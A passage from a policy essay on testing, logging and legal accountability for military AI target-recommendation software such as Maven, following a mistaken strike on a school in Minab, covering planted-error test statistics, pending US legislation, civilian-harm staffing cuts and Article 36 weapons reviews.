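A supplier whose software catches 20 planted errors out of 20 has shown, at 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such errors. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which for small *p* is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses, and more if the software misses any.

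| Errors missed | Planted errors needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 5 | about 1,050 |

The testers have to fix the number of planted errors in advance. If they keep adding errors until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The result also covers only the kinds of error they planted. Software that catches 300 truncated grid references may miss every barracks that has been converted to another use, so a claim about three kinds of error needs about 900 planted errors, 300 of each kind.

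People can't process tens of thousands of records as easily as software can. If one record in ten contains a planted error, 300 errors need 3,000 records, which is 167 shifts at the earlier rate of 18 records a shift. That error rate is also unrealistically high. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. Planting one error per hundred records would therefore test staff more fairly, but reaching 300 errors would take nearly 1,700 shifts.

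A force could reasonably accept a weaker result for its staff. If they catch all 60 planted errors, that shows a miss rate below 5%. With errors planted at a rate of one in ten, the test takes 33 shifts. Repeating it every year is probably more useful than running a single test with 300 errors, because staff leave and suppliers change models.

If forces published how often the safeguards miss each type of error, an enemy could learn which errors to provoke. Forces therefore have a fair reason to keep that breakdown secret, but an inspector with security clearance could see it and publish whether the system met the required rate. The inspector should also choose the errors used in the test, since a supplier who knows them in advance can tune the software to pass.

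### What a decision log has to contain

After a strike on the wrong building, investigators need to know what people could see when they approved it. A database that stores only current entries can't show them, because somebody may have corrected the entry since. The log should therefore keep:

- the target record exactly as it stood at approval, with the origin, date and location error of each claim;
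- the versions of the software, the model, its instructions and the no-strike list;
- what each user's screen displayed, including flags, holds and other candidate buildings;
- who cleared each doubt, when, on what evidence and after how long;
- refusals and withdrawn targets, with reasons;
- the coordinates that went to the unit, and the assessment after the strike.

Such a log would answer the main open question about Minab, which is who saw the alerts on the school's record.

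Nobody should be able to edit the log without being detected. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the codes that follow. Someone outside the command then keeps a copy of the latest code. The log also has to be kept long enough to be available for later trials. The trial judgment against Gotovina came 16 years after the shelling it dealt with.

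Staff who fear that a detailed log of their actions could end up in court may write defensively or discuss their real doubts by phone. The warning about the Belgrade embassy was passed on by phone and got lost. Protecting staff who record an honest doubt, even one that turns out to be wrong, would make them less likely to keep doubts out of the log.

### Correcting every copy

A correction to the main database also has to reach the copies held by allies, planning cells and other programs. If there are 20 copies and each independently has a 95% chance of receiving the correction, the chance that all receive it is only 36% (0.95²⁰).

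Each record therefore needs a permanent number, a version, and a list of everywhere it has been sent. When an analyst finds an error, the software should put every recommendation that used the old version on hold, send the correction to each holder, and send reminders until each one confirms it. Briefings also count as copies, and a language model's summary may repeat the old coordinates long after the database has changed, so the software has to link each summary to the records it was based on.

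Like a dropped recommendation, the wrong version of a location record should stay in the database, marked as withdrawn. If it is deleted, an old file from an ally may reintroduce it.

Analysts also need to look for related errors. If one building's record was wrong because an analyst misread a 2015 image, they need to recheck every other record based on that image. An outside overseer can ask how long it took from discovering an error to the last confirmed correction, and how many targets forces approved from the old version in that time.

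### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

No US rule described here requires the planted-error test. The best-known Pentagon policy on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

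Maven recommends targets, but a person selects them and a separate system carries the weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes finding, cueing and prioritising targets, so a lawyer could argue that it covers software closely tied to one weapon. But the definition treats these as functions of a weapon system, so a stand-alone program that ranks sites for planners is hard to fit within it, even if the program's output determines what the weapon hits.

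Section 1513 of the House defence bill for fiscal 2027 would close much of this gap. The May 2026 text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related policies so that they cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

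The new policies would need rules on approval, testing, training, operator override, audit and periodic review, and the Pentagon would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032. These requirements would help an overseer, but the section sets no standard for the age, origin or location error of target data. It requires testing in proportion to the risk and lets the Pentagon decide how much testing that means. The Pentagon also would not have to suspend any current operation or programme while it writes the policies.

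One clause could weaken testing because it requires procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities", or putting them into use quickly, after material changes to software, models or data. The committee's summary refers instead to rules for "rapid revalidation", which would mean checking the system again. The adjacent Section 1512 sets a goal of deploying new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It keeps existing testing requirements, and 30 days is enough for a planted-error test of the software if the exercise data is ready.

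Section 1513 of the fiscal 2027 defence bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, after an attempt to open debate on the Senate's version had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards attaching the bill to a stopgap funding measure, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026). The negotiators could still change section 1513 or drop it. The fiscal 2026 law, which is in force, also has a section 1513, but it covers a different subject.

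That 2026 law does require a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Testing Maven with planted errors would be a sensible part of that assessment.

Two Senate bills from June 2026 go further on records, though neither is law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* explicitly covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before deployment, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented its known failures and set up logs that investigators could use. Congress would learn which decision-makers were accountable. However, the Pentagon would have to notify Congress only when it first deploys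 a category of application, so replacing the model inside Maven might not trigger the requirement. The bill's list of reportable incidents includes stolen models and poisoned data, but not a ten-year-old record that nobody has tampered with.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of target-selection data and require that operators be told about the quality of the data in use. It would also make one commander accountable for each engagement, however much AI contributed. These are close to the right requirements for a location record. But the bill applies them to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may exclude Maven for the same reason as the directive.

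### The civilian-harm policy and its staff

The Pentagon already had a policy aimed at errors like these. Its 2022 action plan set out steps to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm, and Instruction 3000.17 made this work standing policy in 2023. Both apply whatever software or weapon the forces use, unlike Directive 3000.09.

The number of civilian-harm specialists carrying out this policy fell from more than 150 to about two dozen, according to Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the central office that Congress requires by law, went from 40 staff to nine, and the Pentagon stopped developing a database of incidents, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The centre's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. When the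 monitoring group Airwars tried to report casualties to the command for Latin America, officials replied that they had no means of handling such reports.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that meetings and some funding for the civilian harm reduction programme had stopped, although nobody had formally decided its future. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the department therefore might not be complying with its own instruction. According to Al Jazeera's account of the findings, the department had not fully met any of the plan's main objectives by the end of 2025. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm. Reorganisation could explain vacant posts for a few months, but the Pentagon had also asked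 Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre.

Hegseth polled the commanders who used the civilian-protection programme on a 65% cut, a small central office or outright abolition, and all of them opposed cuts. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. The cuts did not necessarily cause those deaths, because the United States also fought a large air war in the same period. By late August, Hegseth had not signed a proposal to bring the total number of specialists back up to about 70.

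Some civilian protection work has moved to software. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. It could be better for at least some tasks, because software can look at every record on a list and a team of ten can't. The Pentagon has published no comparison, but it could easily make one by testing Maven, a restored team, and the two together on the same planted errors.

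### Britain, NATO and the international talks

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in November 2024. Its scope is better than that of the US approach because it covers AI across defence, including programs that rank targets but don't fire weapons. Each part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Like Directive 3000.09, though, the British directive is an internal policy, so the ministry can change it. It also doesn't cover an old-fashioned database full of outdated entries, because that isn't AI.

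NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including accountability, traceability and reliability. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its operations command. The principles would support a demand for logs and tests, but they don't set an acceptable error rate, and each ally applies its own law. Allies met in Brussels in September 2026 to continue joint work on civilian harm, but the United States stayed away, according to Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026).

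International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, had until the review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument on these weapons. The group's draft describes weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention, which excludes software that only produces a list of targets for an officer. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

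Decision support gets more attention in two looser forums, a UN General Assembly process on military AI and a series of summits on its responsible use. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration that called for human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it.

### Whether the software needs a weapons review

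Article 36 of Additional Protocol I may already require a stronger review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether a program like Maven counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

Those who say targeting support software doesn't need a legal review point out that the software injures nobody. A means of warfare is usually defined as a weapon, a weapon system or a platform for attacks. Maps, binoculars and radios also help forces find targets, and no state reviews every radio. If giving advice on targets were enough to require a review, a spreadsheet of targets would need one, and lawyers would have less time for the weapons that must be reviewed.

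The case for review rests on the words "or method" in Article 36, which would add nothing if the article covered only hardware. A method of warfare is a way of conducting hostilities, so a force that cuts the time it takes to plan 1,000 strikes from two weeks to a few hours has arguably adopted a new one. Unlike binoculars, decision-support systems can also rank buildings and omit a clinic from the picture. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that a review should cover these systems because they shape the decisions on which lawful attacks depend.

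The second view seems better for software that recommends particular targets, and weaker for a program that only displays a map. States could draw the line by function and review any tool whose output can add a building to a strike list or remove it. Several dozen spreadsheets might qualify, but a short review of each would not take much work.

The dispute over the meaning of Article 36 has less practical effect than the amount of debate suggests. The duty to verify each target applies whatever the article means. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, although its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Reviews are mostly secret, and many treaty members have no regular procedure for them. Most importantly, lawyers review a system before it is used, but its records keep ageing afterwards. A review in 2024 could have approved Maven's design without anyone opening the entry for the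 school in Minab. Lawyers would help more by making approval depend on a measured miss rate, a limit on the age of data and a new review whenever the model changes.

### Who answers for the data

Five parties handle a location between the first observation and the strike, and each has information that the others lack.

| Party | What it is best placed to know | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
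| Data owner | Where each entry came from and how old it is | Keeping entries current and correcting every copy |
| Software supplier | Which checks the program runs and what it drops on import | An honest list of those checks, and holds that work |
| Model developer | Where the model fails in tests | Error rates for the intended use, and notice of changes |
| Commander | What waiting would cost and which doubts remain | Verifying the target and refusing it if doubt remains |
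| State | All of the above, if it asks | The whole process, including staff, money and reparation |

With open-weight models, the developer may not know that a military uses its work. Whoever installs the model then has to measure its errors.

An out-of-date record can go unnoticed when each party believes that another checks its age. The agency that owns the record expects planners to recheck it before a strike. Planners expect the agency to keep it current, or the software to warn them. The supplier considers the data the customer's responsibility, as Palantir did after Minab. These beliefs are understandable, but if the agency, the planners and the supplier each skip the check 70% of the time, independently, 34% of records go unchecked (0.7³). The share could be higher, because all three may rely on the same reassuring briefing.

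A simple remedy is for the data owner, the supplier and the command to sign a written list of checks that names one party responsible for each. If nobody has signed for checking the age of imagery, records that depend on that imagery stay on hold. Others may repeat a check, but responsibility for it doesn't pass to them just because someone assumes it has.

A force can impose that list by contract, by regulation or by command.

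A contract can require the supplier to pass the planted-error test, state which checks the software omits, keep logs in a form that outsiders can read, and give an independent tester access. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both versions of the 2027 defence bill would by default give the government broad rights in software it pays for, but the Senate's version covers only noncommercial products. The Senate's rule might therefore not apply to a company that sells Maven as a commercial product.

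Only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the public may never see it. Victims can't easily sue the supplier either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. The last condition gives suppliers a good reason to state in writing that their software doesn't check the age of records. A model developer can also write limits into its contract, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a customer this large may punish a supplier for insisting on them.

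Regulation binds every supplier and every command, and it still applies when the contractor changes. But it is slow, and legislators who can't see classified systems tend to use vague words like "appropriate". Laws also have to be enforced. The Center of Excellence was supported by a statute, a plan and an instruction, but it still lost three-quarters of its staff.

A command rule can take effect within a day. For example, a general could order that no fixed site goes on a target list until an analyst has examined an image from the past 90 days and confirmed the building's present use. The order would be easy to understand and require no purchases. However, the same general can suspend it just before a war, when it is most needed.

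It probably makes sense to start with the command rule, then write the test into the next contract, and use legislation to prevent either from being quietly dropped. A law requiring an inspector outside the chain of command to report the miss rate every year would do more to prevent this than a law requiring an office to exist. An office could stay open with nine staff even after the force had stopped checking its records, but the force would then have trouble catching all 300 planted errors, and the miss rate would show the lapse.
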